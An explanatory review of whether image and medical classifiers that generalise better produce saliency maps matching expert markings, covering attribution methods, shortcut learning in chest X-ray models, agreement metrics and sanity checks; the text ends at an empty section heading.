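# Do models that generalise better produce feature attributions that match human domain concepts?

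## What attribution maps show and why generalisation might improve them

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's prediction. The parts may be pixels in a photograph, letters in a DNA sequence or atoms in a molecule. Researchers compute these maps because nobody can work out a network's reasoning by reading its parameters. Even DenseNet-121, a common network for medical images, has about seven million of them. People can compare a map with what they already know. If it highlights the features an expert would point to, many researchers take that as a sign that the network has learned the right thing, and they expect better networks to produce such maps more often.

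*CheXNet* (2017), for example, describes a 121-layer network that takes a chest X-ray and outputs the probability of pneumonia and a heatmap of the areas most indicative of the disease. The network outperformed the average radiologist on its test images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the network and tested it on 34,257 held-out X-rays from three American hospital systems, with less reassuring results.

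### Four ways to compute a map

The simplest attribution method is the input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to image classifiers. In a linear model, the weight on a pixel measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

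Here S is the network's score for one class, such as pneumonia. The map shows the size of w at each pixel, so a tiny change to a pixel with a high value would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues remarked that one could expect such pixels to match the object's location.

A gradient can be zero even where the input matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and x gets no credit for a rise that x alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ (for photographs, usually a black image), moves in a straight line to the real input x and accumulates the gradients on the way:

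IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline. A pixel that already equals the baseline scores zero, so with a black baseline, all black areas of an X-ray score zero.

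Grad-CAM works inside the network instead of at the pixels. In a convolutional network, the last convolutional layer produces a set of small grids Aᵏ, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score y over the Z cells of each grid to get that grid's weight, then add up the weighted grids and keep only the positive part:

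αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 × 14 cells in the networks they used, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because of the formula, the map omits all evidence against the class and can be only as detailed as the network's architecture allows.

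Occlusion, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), needs no gradients. It covers one part of the image, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) applies this to chest X-rays, setting one cell of a 15 × 15 grid to zero at a time. A cell's score is the network's output for the whole image minus its output with that cell blanked. This takes one run per cell, and the blanked images are unlike any in the training data.

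These methods measure different quantities and often give different results for the same prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method rests on assumptions, because its definition of importance depends on choices such as the baseline, the path or how a feature is removed.

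### Three senses of generalising better

Test accuracy is performance on unseen data from the same source as the training data. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. On other patients from the same two hospitals, the network reached an AUC of 0.931. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

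Out-of-distribution accuracy is performance on data whose source or conditions differ from those of the training data. On X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana, the same model's AUC was 0.815. The Indiana set included only 39 pneumonia cases, so this estimate is uncertain (0.745 to 0.885), but even the top of that range is well below 0.931.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep predicting correctly when small changes, chosen to cause errors, are made to its input. In a typical test, an attacking program can shift every pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice. Adversarial training makes a network more robust by including images altered in this way in its training.

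A network can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 32 × 32 pixel medical images, some with adversarial training and some without. They measured accuracy, averaged over classes, on ordinary test images, on images with blur, noise, compression or similar corruptions, and on adversarially attacked images.

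| Task and training | Same-source test | Corrupted images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| Retinal scans, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

The standard networks score highest in the first column but not in the other two. A high score in one of those two does not always come with a high score in the other. On pneumonia X-rays, the adversarially trained network kept 73.85% accuracy under attack but was not the best on corrupted images. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) likewise reports that adversarial training made COVID-19 X-ray classifiers more resistant to attack but left them sensitive to changes in the data. Artificial corruptions are also milder than the shift in Indiana,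 where patients, machines and procedures all changed at once.

### Shortcuts

The drop in Indiana probably occurred because the model had learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, and Zech and colleagues found that ranking the images by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified over 99.9% of the images from both places. One clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right.

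To check that differences in prevalence were to blame, they drew training sets of equal size that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When prevalence was 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The higher AUC on the same hospitals was therefore a result of the difference in prevalence.

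A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the real reason for it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network can therefore classify the images by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on test images from the same source, so those images can't show which rule the network learned. When the shapes move to new positions, a standard network's accuracy falls to chance, which shows that it had learned position. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" only for rules that fail when conditions change in this way. The wider sense also includes irrelevant features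 that still predict the label under other conditions.

Newer models still have this problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) calls it an open problem in medical image classification and traces it to large differences in disease prevalence between groups of images, which is consistent with the experiment on the two hospitals. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that pacemakers, tubes and lines are often easier to detect on an X-ray than the disease they accompany, and can affect predictions more. Standard evaluation tends to miss the problem because test sets often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) observes.

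### The argument for expecting better maps

The cloudy patch that pneumonia leaves in the lung still predicts the disease when the hospital changes, but a metal token in the X-ray does not. A network that stays accurate in new hospitals must therefore be using the patch, which radiologists know is the reason for the diagnosis and can outline. An attribution map shows which parts of an image the network uses, so the map of a network that generalises should fall inside the radiologist's outline, and the map of one that doesn't should fall elsewhere.

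The first step of the argument has some support. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a pneumonia classifier not to rely on the direction from which the X-ray was taken, a cue unrelated to the lungs, and its predictions at outside hospitals improved. The reasoning is slightly different for adversarial robustness. A tiny change to the pixels can flip a faint pattern that no person sees, but it cannot erase a visible patch, so a robust network has to depend on visible features. The argument is weakest for test accuracy, because a shortcut present in both training and test images raises the score.

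Researchers have judged models by their attribution maps, expecting models that generalise better to produce maps that better match domain concepts. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made identical predictions. According to Viviano and colleagues, some researchers in earlier medical studies attributed poor generalisation partly to confounding features because the maps did not highlight what an expert would use, and others took maps as evidence that a model was behaving properly. Viviano and colleagues began their own work under the same assumption.

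A model that generalises better may still produce attributions that do not match an expert's marking, because features other than the expert's may also generalise, the attribution method may incorrectly identify what the network uses, or the marking may be incomplete.

Chest drains show how a feature other than the disease can generalise. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, so drains accompany the condition across hospitals. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite a network that reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They measured a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on both images and medical text, though some of their drain labels proved wrong. Zech and colleagues warn that a model exploiting common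 medical practice may generalise well and still be of little use, for instance to an untreated emergency patient.

Other predictive features are invisible. Mouton and colleagues took X-rays that a trained network classified correctly, altered each one imperceptibly until the network assigned it a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. A radiologist would see the old X-rays with many wrong labels. A new network trained only on this collection reached 81.62% accuracy on the original pneumonia test images with their true labels, where guessing gives 50%. It could only have learned this from the invisible patterns, which are real regularities in the data that no expert would mark.

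The attribution method itself can fail, as when the gradient of the flat function above misses the only input that matters. Such errors are hard to catch in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that separated errors in the method from errors in the model, or either from the side effects of altering the input. If a map misses the lungs, the network may be using the metal token, or the method may have failed.

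Expert markings are also incomplete. *CheXNet* describes pneumonia on X-rays as often vague and easy to confuse with other conditions. Zech and colleagues note that the diagnosis also depends on the patient's symptoms and history, so an outline of the lung patch records only part of what a doctor uses. Images may also hold information that doctors cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes experiments in which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease relied on cues to patients' sex and race that people could not see in the brain scans. Those cues were shortcuts, but a genuine sign of disease could be just as hard to see. Geirhos and colleagues add that the aim in medicine may be to outperform people rather than to match their reasoning perfectly.

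### Faithful maps and sensible-looking maps

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how sensible the map looks to people. If a network recognises the hospital from a metal token in the image, a map that highlights the token is faithful but implausible, and it is useful as a warning. A map that highlights the patient's lungs instead would look plausible but misrepresent what the network used.

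A map can be both faithful and plausible even when the network uses a shortcut. When Zech and colleagues divided X-rays from the NIH into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the scanner or the image processing evidently appear across most of each X-ray. A network could pick up these traces from pixels inside the lungs, and an accurate map would then highlight the area a radiologist examines without showing that the network was using the traces.

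Researchers often test a map's faithfulness by altering the highest-scoring pixels and checking whether the network's output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in training. Comparing the map with an expert's marking avoids this problem, but it measures plausibility, and it shows something about what the network has learned only if the map is also faithful.

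Since the three senses of generalising better can pull apart, the expectation amounts to three separate questions, each of which could have its own answer:

- Do networks with higher test accuracy, such as a higher AUC on new patients from the training hospitals, produce attribution maps that agree more closely with experts' markings?
- Do networks with higher out-of-distribution accuracy, such as those that hold up in a hospital they were not trained on, produce maps that agree more closely?
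- Do networks with greater adversarial robustness, whose predictions survive deliberate small changes to the image, produce maps that agree more closely?

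## How agreement with expert concepts is measured

Answering any of the three questions requires an agreement score, which measures how well an attribution map matches a marking of what matters in the input. The score depends on who made the marking, which formula compares it with the map, and how high an uninformative map would score. Any of these can change which of two networks seems to match experts better.

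### What the markings record

Experts mark a finding most directly by outlining it. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital on which radiologists outlined ten findings pixel by pixel. An outline shows where a finding is visible, but not which part of it convinced the radiologist. Many datasets have only rectangular boxes, which also include some of the surroundings. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) points out that in ChestX-ray14, a widely used NIH collection, one radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes after seeing a keyword that software had extracted from the patient's report. The boxes are therefore not an independent opinion on whether the disease is present.

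Researchers have asked ordinary people which parts of everyday photographs matter for recognising objects. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, built an online game called ClickMe for this. A player paints over the most informative parts of a photograph while a neural network tries to identify the object from the painted parts alone. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, about 2.4 per image. In photographs of animals, they mostly painted the face. Researchers still use these maps, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

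Linsley and colleagues also checked that the painted parts help people. They showed partly hidden images to other volunteers, who had about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. The volunteers reached their best accuracy when they could see 40% of the painted area, or 6% of the image. A second group saw the parts that people had moved a mouse over while looking at the images with no task. That group reached its best accuracy only when the whole image was visible.

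Eye tracking records where people looked, which may not be what decided their answer. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although the eye tracker showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. More often, radiologists look at many healthy places to rule out disease. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, therefore expected some mismatch between gaze and attribution maps.

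Eye-tracking data does not always come from experts. Stefani and colleagues compared networks with three sets of gaze data. The first came from a single radiologist reading X-rays. The second came from 25 people with no knowledge of birds, who looked at bird photographs just after comparing two similar species. The third came from 20 people who looked at photographs of faces without a task.

In molecular biology, the marking can come from a physical measurement instead of a person's judgement. In a DNA sequence, the marked letters are those occupied by a motif, a short pattern to which a protein binds. For a small molecule attached to a protein, researchers can use the measured three-dimensional structure to mark the atoms within a set distance of the protein. These markings are also imperfect. A motif can occur by chance where the protein never binds, and an atom can touch the protein but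 add little to the strength of the bond.

### The main scores

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions. Researchers first apply a threshold to the attribution map, keeping only the pixels above some value. If A is the region they keep and B is the expert's marking, then

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Intersection over union is 1 if the model's highlighted region and the expert's marking are identical, and 0 if they do not overlap. A box ρ times as large as the marking can't score above 1/ρ, even if it contains the whole marking. Qiu drew boxes around the areas of chest X-rays highlighted by class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM. The median box was 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's, so it could score at most 0.17.

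The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), needs no threshold because it uses only the highest-scoring pixel in the map. If that pixel lies inside the marking, the map scores a hit:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Medical researchers call the same quantity the hit rate. It is easy to understand, but it ignores the rest of the map, so a map with one bright pixel on the tumour and everything else outside it still counts as a hit. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) therefore also reports IoU, which depends on the full shape of the highlighted area. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes another option, which is to calculate what share of the map's total value falls inside the marking.

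Clicks and gaze produce graded maps with no sharp edge, so researchers often compare them with attribution maps by rank correlation. They rank all the pixels in each map from least to most important and calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of ranks. Since people do not agree perfectly with each other, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, divide by the agreement between people:

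agreement = ρ(model, people) / ρ(people, people)

To get the denominator, they repeatedly split the ClickMe players into two random halves and correlated the halves' maps, which gave 0.66. A model with a raw correlation of 0.33 has 50% agreement. Linsley and colleagues instead correlated the maps of two individual players at a time, which are noisier, and got 0.58. With that denominator, the same model would have 57% agreement.

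A fourth kind of score considers every possible threshold at once. Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, a study from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, treat the map as if it were a classifier of pixels. They set each pixel in the expert's marking to 1 and every other pixel to 0, rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, flatten both into long lists, and compute the AUC, the same quantity that the hospital studies use for diagnoses:

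AUC = P(s_in > s_out) + ½ P(s_in = s_out)

Here s_in is the map's value at a random pixel inside the marking and s_out its value at a random pixel outside.

One of the paper's examples, a photograph of kahikatea trees, shows why it avoids thresholds. At a threshold of 0, 29% of the highlighted pixels were on the trees (the precision), and they covered 48% of the trees' area (the recall). At 0.1, precision was 66% and recall was 11%, and at 0.2 they were 64% and 4%. The IoU for this single map therefore falls from about 0.22 to 0.10 and then 0.04 as the threshold rises, while its AUC is 0.64 whatever the threshold.

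In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) found that the AUC is largely insensitive to low values in the wrong places, so faint values spread across the background barely lower a map's score. For outlines, *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) instead uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which also covers all thresholds.

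### How two scores can disagree on one map

Stefani and colleagues give a formal account of such differences. They rescale the attribution map and the gaze map so that the values in each add up to 1, and call the results P and Q. Two of their three scores are chi-square similarity (CSS) and the Pearson correlation (PCC):

CSS = 1 − Σ (P − Q)² / (P + Q)

PCC = Σ (P − μ)(Q − μ) / √[Σ (P − μ)² · Σ (Q − μ)²]

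The sums run over all pixels, and μ is the mean pixel value, which is the same for both maps. CSS depends on how much of the total would have to move to turn one map into the other. PCC depends only on whether the two maps rise and fall in the same places, so multiplying a map by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change PCC. Stefani and colleagues conclude that two maps can have a CSS near 1 and a PCC near 0 if they cover the same region with unrelated intensities.

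A four-pixel image shows this. Let P be (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) and Q be (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). Only the two middle pixels differ, by 0.1 each, so CSS is 1 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.96. The products in the numerator of PCC cancel, so PCC is 0. A flat map, with 0.25 everywhere, contains no information but would have a higher CSS of 0.98.

The same thing happened with real chest X-rays, where one network's maps had an average CSS of 0.87 and an average PCC of −0.01. Stefani and colleagues take this to mean that the maps found the right region but not the right intensities within it. But if the network's map and the radiologist's were confined to the same small part of the image, both would be near zero everywhere else, and that alone would make the correlation positive. Another explanation is that both maps were spread thinly over most of the X-ray, which could produce a high CSS with no correlation. If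 so, the high CSS is weak evidence that the network used what the radiologist looked at.

### The chance level

A score means little without the chance level, the agreement that an uninformative map would reach. For IoU it depends on size. Suppose that the highlighted region and the expert's marking each cover a fraction m of the image, and that their positions are unrelated. A pixel then lies in both with probability m² and in at least one with probability 2m − m², so

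IoU by chance ≈ m² / (2m − m²) = m / (2 − m)

The chance level of intersection over union (IoU) is about 0.05 if the attributed region and the expert marking each cover a tenth of the image (m = 0.1), and 0.33 if each covers half (m = 0.5). For regions of different sizes a and b, it is ab / (a + b − ab). In the pointing game, the chance level is the share of the image that the marking covers. The chance level is 0.5 for the AUC and 0 for a correlation, whatever the size of the marking.

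A simple correction puts scores with different chance levels on one scale:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance-corrected IoU is 0 for a map no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. In an invented example, model A has lower test accuracy than model B. One team tests model A's maps on small lung growths, where the map and the expert's marking each cover a tenth of the image, and gets an IoU of 0.30. Another team tests model B's maps on a disease where each covers half the image, and gets 0.40. These raw scores suggest that the more accurate model agrees better with experts. But chance alone would give about 0.05 for model A and 0.33 for model B. The corrected scores are (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.26 for model A and (0.40 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.10 for model B, so the less accurate model agrees better.

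Dividing by the agreement between people does not remove the chance level. Linsley and colleagues compared two players' clicks on two different photographs, which should be unrelated, and still found a correlation of 0.18. Dividing this by 0.58, the agreement between people, gives 31%, so a map made for the wrong photograph would still score about 31%. One of their networks, trained only to recognise objects, scored 63%. Rescaling the scores so that 31% becomes zero and 100% stays the same reduces this to 46%.

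### Centre bias

Two people's clicks on unrelated photographs match partly because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Any map that highlights the middle therefore agrees with the marking fairly often, whatever the picture shows. This effect, centre bias, makes the chance level for random positions too low. Several studies have measured how well one can do by always choosing the centre:

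| Images and score | Always the centre | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 photographs, pointing game | 69.5% | 76.0–79.3% (input gradient, three networks) | *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* |
| COCO photographs, pointing game | 27.7% | 37.1–42.6% (input gradient, three networks) | *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* |
| ImageNet photographs, share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 | 52.5% | 63.5% (CAM, average of three networks) | *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* |
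| Photographs with eye tracking, AUC | 0.78 | 0.80 (gaze of one other person) | Bylinskii and colleagues |

Maps that always point to the centre, whatever the image shows, would score 70% in the pointing game on VOC07. They would score much lower on COCO, because its photographs often show several objects. Fel and colleagues used the average of all ClickMe maps as their control, and only 42 of the 84 networks they tested matched people's clicks better than this fixed map did.

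In X-rays the bias arises because the heart and lungs are always in roughly the same place. Qiu tested for it by moving each box that a method produced, without changing its size, for instance to a random spot or the centre of the image. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position met the overlap criterion every time. CAM and Grad-CAM beat the best of the repositioned boxes on only two to four of seven findings in ChestX-ray14, and on two of eight in CheXlocalize. Three radiologists did so on four to seven findings, which shows that the test can be passed.

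Correcting for centre bias can reverse a ranking of real networks. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had gaze data from five radiologists on 91 chest X-rays. One radiologist's gaze had a correlation of 0.632 with the average of the other four, but a plain filled-in outline of the lung region did just as well, at 0.637. They then tested Grad-CAM maps from two networks with almost equal test accuracy, one of which had attention gates, components that give more weight to some parts of the image. To correct for centre bias, they subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays.

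| Map | Correlation with gaze | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Outline of the lung region | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Network without attention gates | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 |

The network without gates is clearly ahead before the correction and behind after it. The corrected scores are tiny even for the radiologists, which suggests that their gaze patterns agree mostly because they all look at the lungs. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that corrections of this kind penalise any map that favours the centre, but the disease is sometimes there.

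### Disagreement between experts

Experts do not draw identical outlines, so even a map of exactly what one expert uses would not score 1 against another expert's marking. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), radiologists marked the most representative point of 520 findings. Their point fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the peak of the Grad-CAM map from DenseNet-121. The network falls 42.5 percentage points short of a perfect score, but the radiologists fall 11.2 points short themselves, which is about a quarter of the network's gap.

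Part of the disagreement reflects real differences in how people do the task. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) describes Clicktionary, the two-person game that ClickMe developed from. Players agreed strongly overall, but their skill at the game affected the maps they produced. Averaging over many people smooths out such differences, and it also hides that more than one set of features can be enough to recognise an object.

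Agreement between experts is a useful yardstick, but a network can score above it. *CheXseg* (2021) trained a network to outline findings on X-rays, partly from experts' own outlines. Its IoU with the reference outlines was higher than the radiologists' on three findings, by 30% for fluid around the lungs and by 156% for partial lung collapse. This is probably because the network could learn the drawing habits of the people who made the reference outlines, while the radiologists in the comparison followed their own. A score divided by human agreement can therefore exceed 100% without the network recognising the disease better than a doctor.

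### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same images, because the scores depend on the mix of findings. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* reports that, at the NIH hospital, DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM peak fell inside the radiologist's box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts but only 48.7% of all annotated findings. The same network would have a higher hit rate on a test set with a larger share of enlarged hearts.

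The attribution method has to be the same for every network compared, down to its details. Grad-CAM makes one map per disease, and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tried three ways of merging these into a single map. For their network without attention gates, the correlation with gaze was 0.252, 0.408 or 0.437 depending on the merging method, a wider range than the difference between their two networks. Some comparisons can't use the same attribution method throughout, because methods designed for one type of network do not work well on another. Stefani and colleagues used Grad-CAM and related methods for a convolutional network and other methods for their remaining networks, so a difference in agreement could come from either the network or the method.

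Smoothing affects agreement scores because raw gradient maps are speckled, while people's clicks and gaze form broad patches. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports that a slight blur improved the pointing-game accuracy of gradient maps. Bylinskii and colleagues found that one common overlap score reaches its maximum only when the map is exactly as blurred as the human reference, and drops steeply otherwise. A model whose maps are naturally smoother can therefore score higher for reasons unrelated to which features it uses.

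Thresholds can mislead in the same way. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* re-examined five techniques that were supposed to locate objects better than CAM. Some mainly enlarged the highlighted area, which looks like an improvement at a fixed threshold. When each technique had its best threshold and the same amount of tuning data, the most successful one beat CAM by only 0.2 percentage points on average. A fair comparison uses the same procedure to choose every model's threshold, though the resulting values may differ. Tuning images should also be separate from test images, as in *MedicalPatchNet*.

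A map explains the network's score for one class, either the class it predicted or the correct one. This choice matters especially when testing whether more accurate models agree better with experts. Stefani and colleagues explain the predicted class. If a network mistakes pneumonia for heart failure, they compare its map for heart failure with the gaze of a radiologist who was looking at pneumonia. A more accurate network makes fewer such mistakes, so its average agreement could be higher even if its map for each disease were no better. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* avoids this problem by always using the map for the correct class.

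## How a map can look meaningful when the model has not learned the concept

A network that has learned nothing can still produce a sensible-looking map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of the hand. They mapped one X-ray with Guided Backprop, a variant of the input gradient, then replaced all the network's parameters with random numbers and made the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so the original map was no evidence of what the network had learned.

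### Random weights and shuffled labels

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights change. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, working from the output back to the input, and after each step compared the new map of an image with the original. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

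"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests networks trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks were trained until they gave the assigned label for over 95% of the training images. Such a network can only have memorised those images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. If its maps match those of a properly trained network, the maps cannot explain how an image's content determines its label.

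The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, failed. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many of the weights were random. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backprop map changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit.

With integrated gradients, the shape of a photographed bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The sizes of the scores also kept much of their original order, but their signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. This is a problem for measuring agreement with experts. An expert's outline has no signs, so researchers often compare it with the sizes of the scores alone, the part of the map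 that depends least on what the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network or training, yet its output looked strikingly similar to the Guided Backprop maps. Edges often coincide with the features that seem to identify an object, so a person can easily mistake a map of edges for an explanation of the model's decision.

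### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results depend on the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may respond mostly to the digit too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then match even if the attribution method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of training on the map of an image x as an average over different tasks t:

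Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map from a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map from an untrained network. The sum can still be nonzero when the difference on one task is zero.

They then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a part of the image that an untrained network would not single out. They added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures of digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In a harder task, they joined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only one determined the label. After training, the Guided Backprop map highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's map highlighted both photographs. The evidence consists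 of example maps, but it shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a useless method can pass. Researchers often compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains this term for each small patch of two maps A and B:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

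σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. An attribution method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why the input gradient did so well.

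Binder and colleagues also note that randomising only the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on the grass, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain dominant. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of signals, equal in number, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. Their theorem implies that, with random weights, the weak group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding a positive total from the strong group. A faithful map should therefore change only to a limited extent when the top layers are randomised.

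In their own comparison, they blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's output fell. By this measure, Guided Backprop was substantially more faithful than the input gradient or integrated gradients, though it had done worse than both in the randomisation test. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the network's weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

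Even if Guided Backprop works on other images, its map of the hand X-ray is no evidence that the trained network has learned which bones matter, because an untrained network also produces that map.

Researchers still use the tests, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* treats them as one diagnostic among several, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a version that averages the results over noisy copies of the input to make them more stable. A map can look like the output of an edge detector and still depend on the network's weights. The attribution method introduced in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) produces such maps, but on 100 photographs, the areas it highlighted for a trained network and a fully randomised one had an average intersection over union of only 0.042.

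Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. Passing also does not imply agreement with experts. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared networks with and without pretraining on a large set of other images. Pretraining generally made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently increase their agreement with the marked regions.

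### Why an untrained network can give a sensible map

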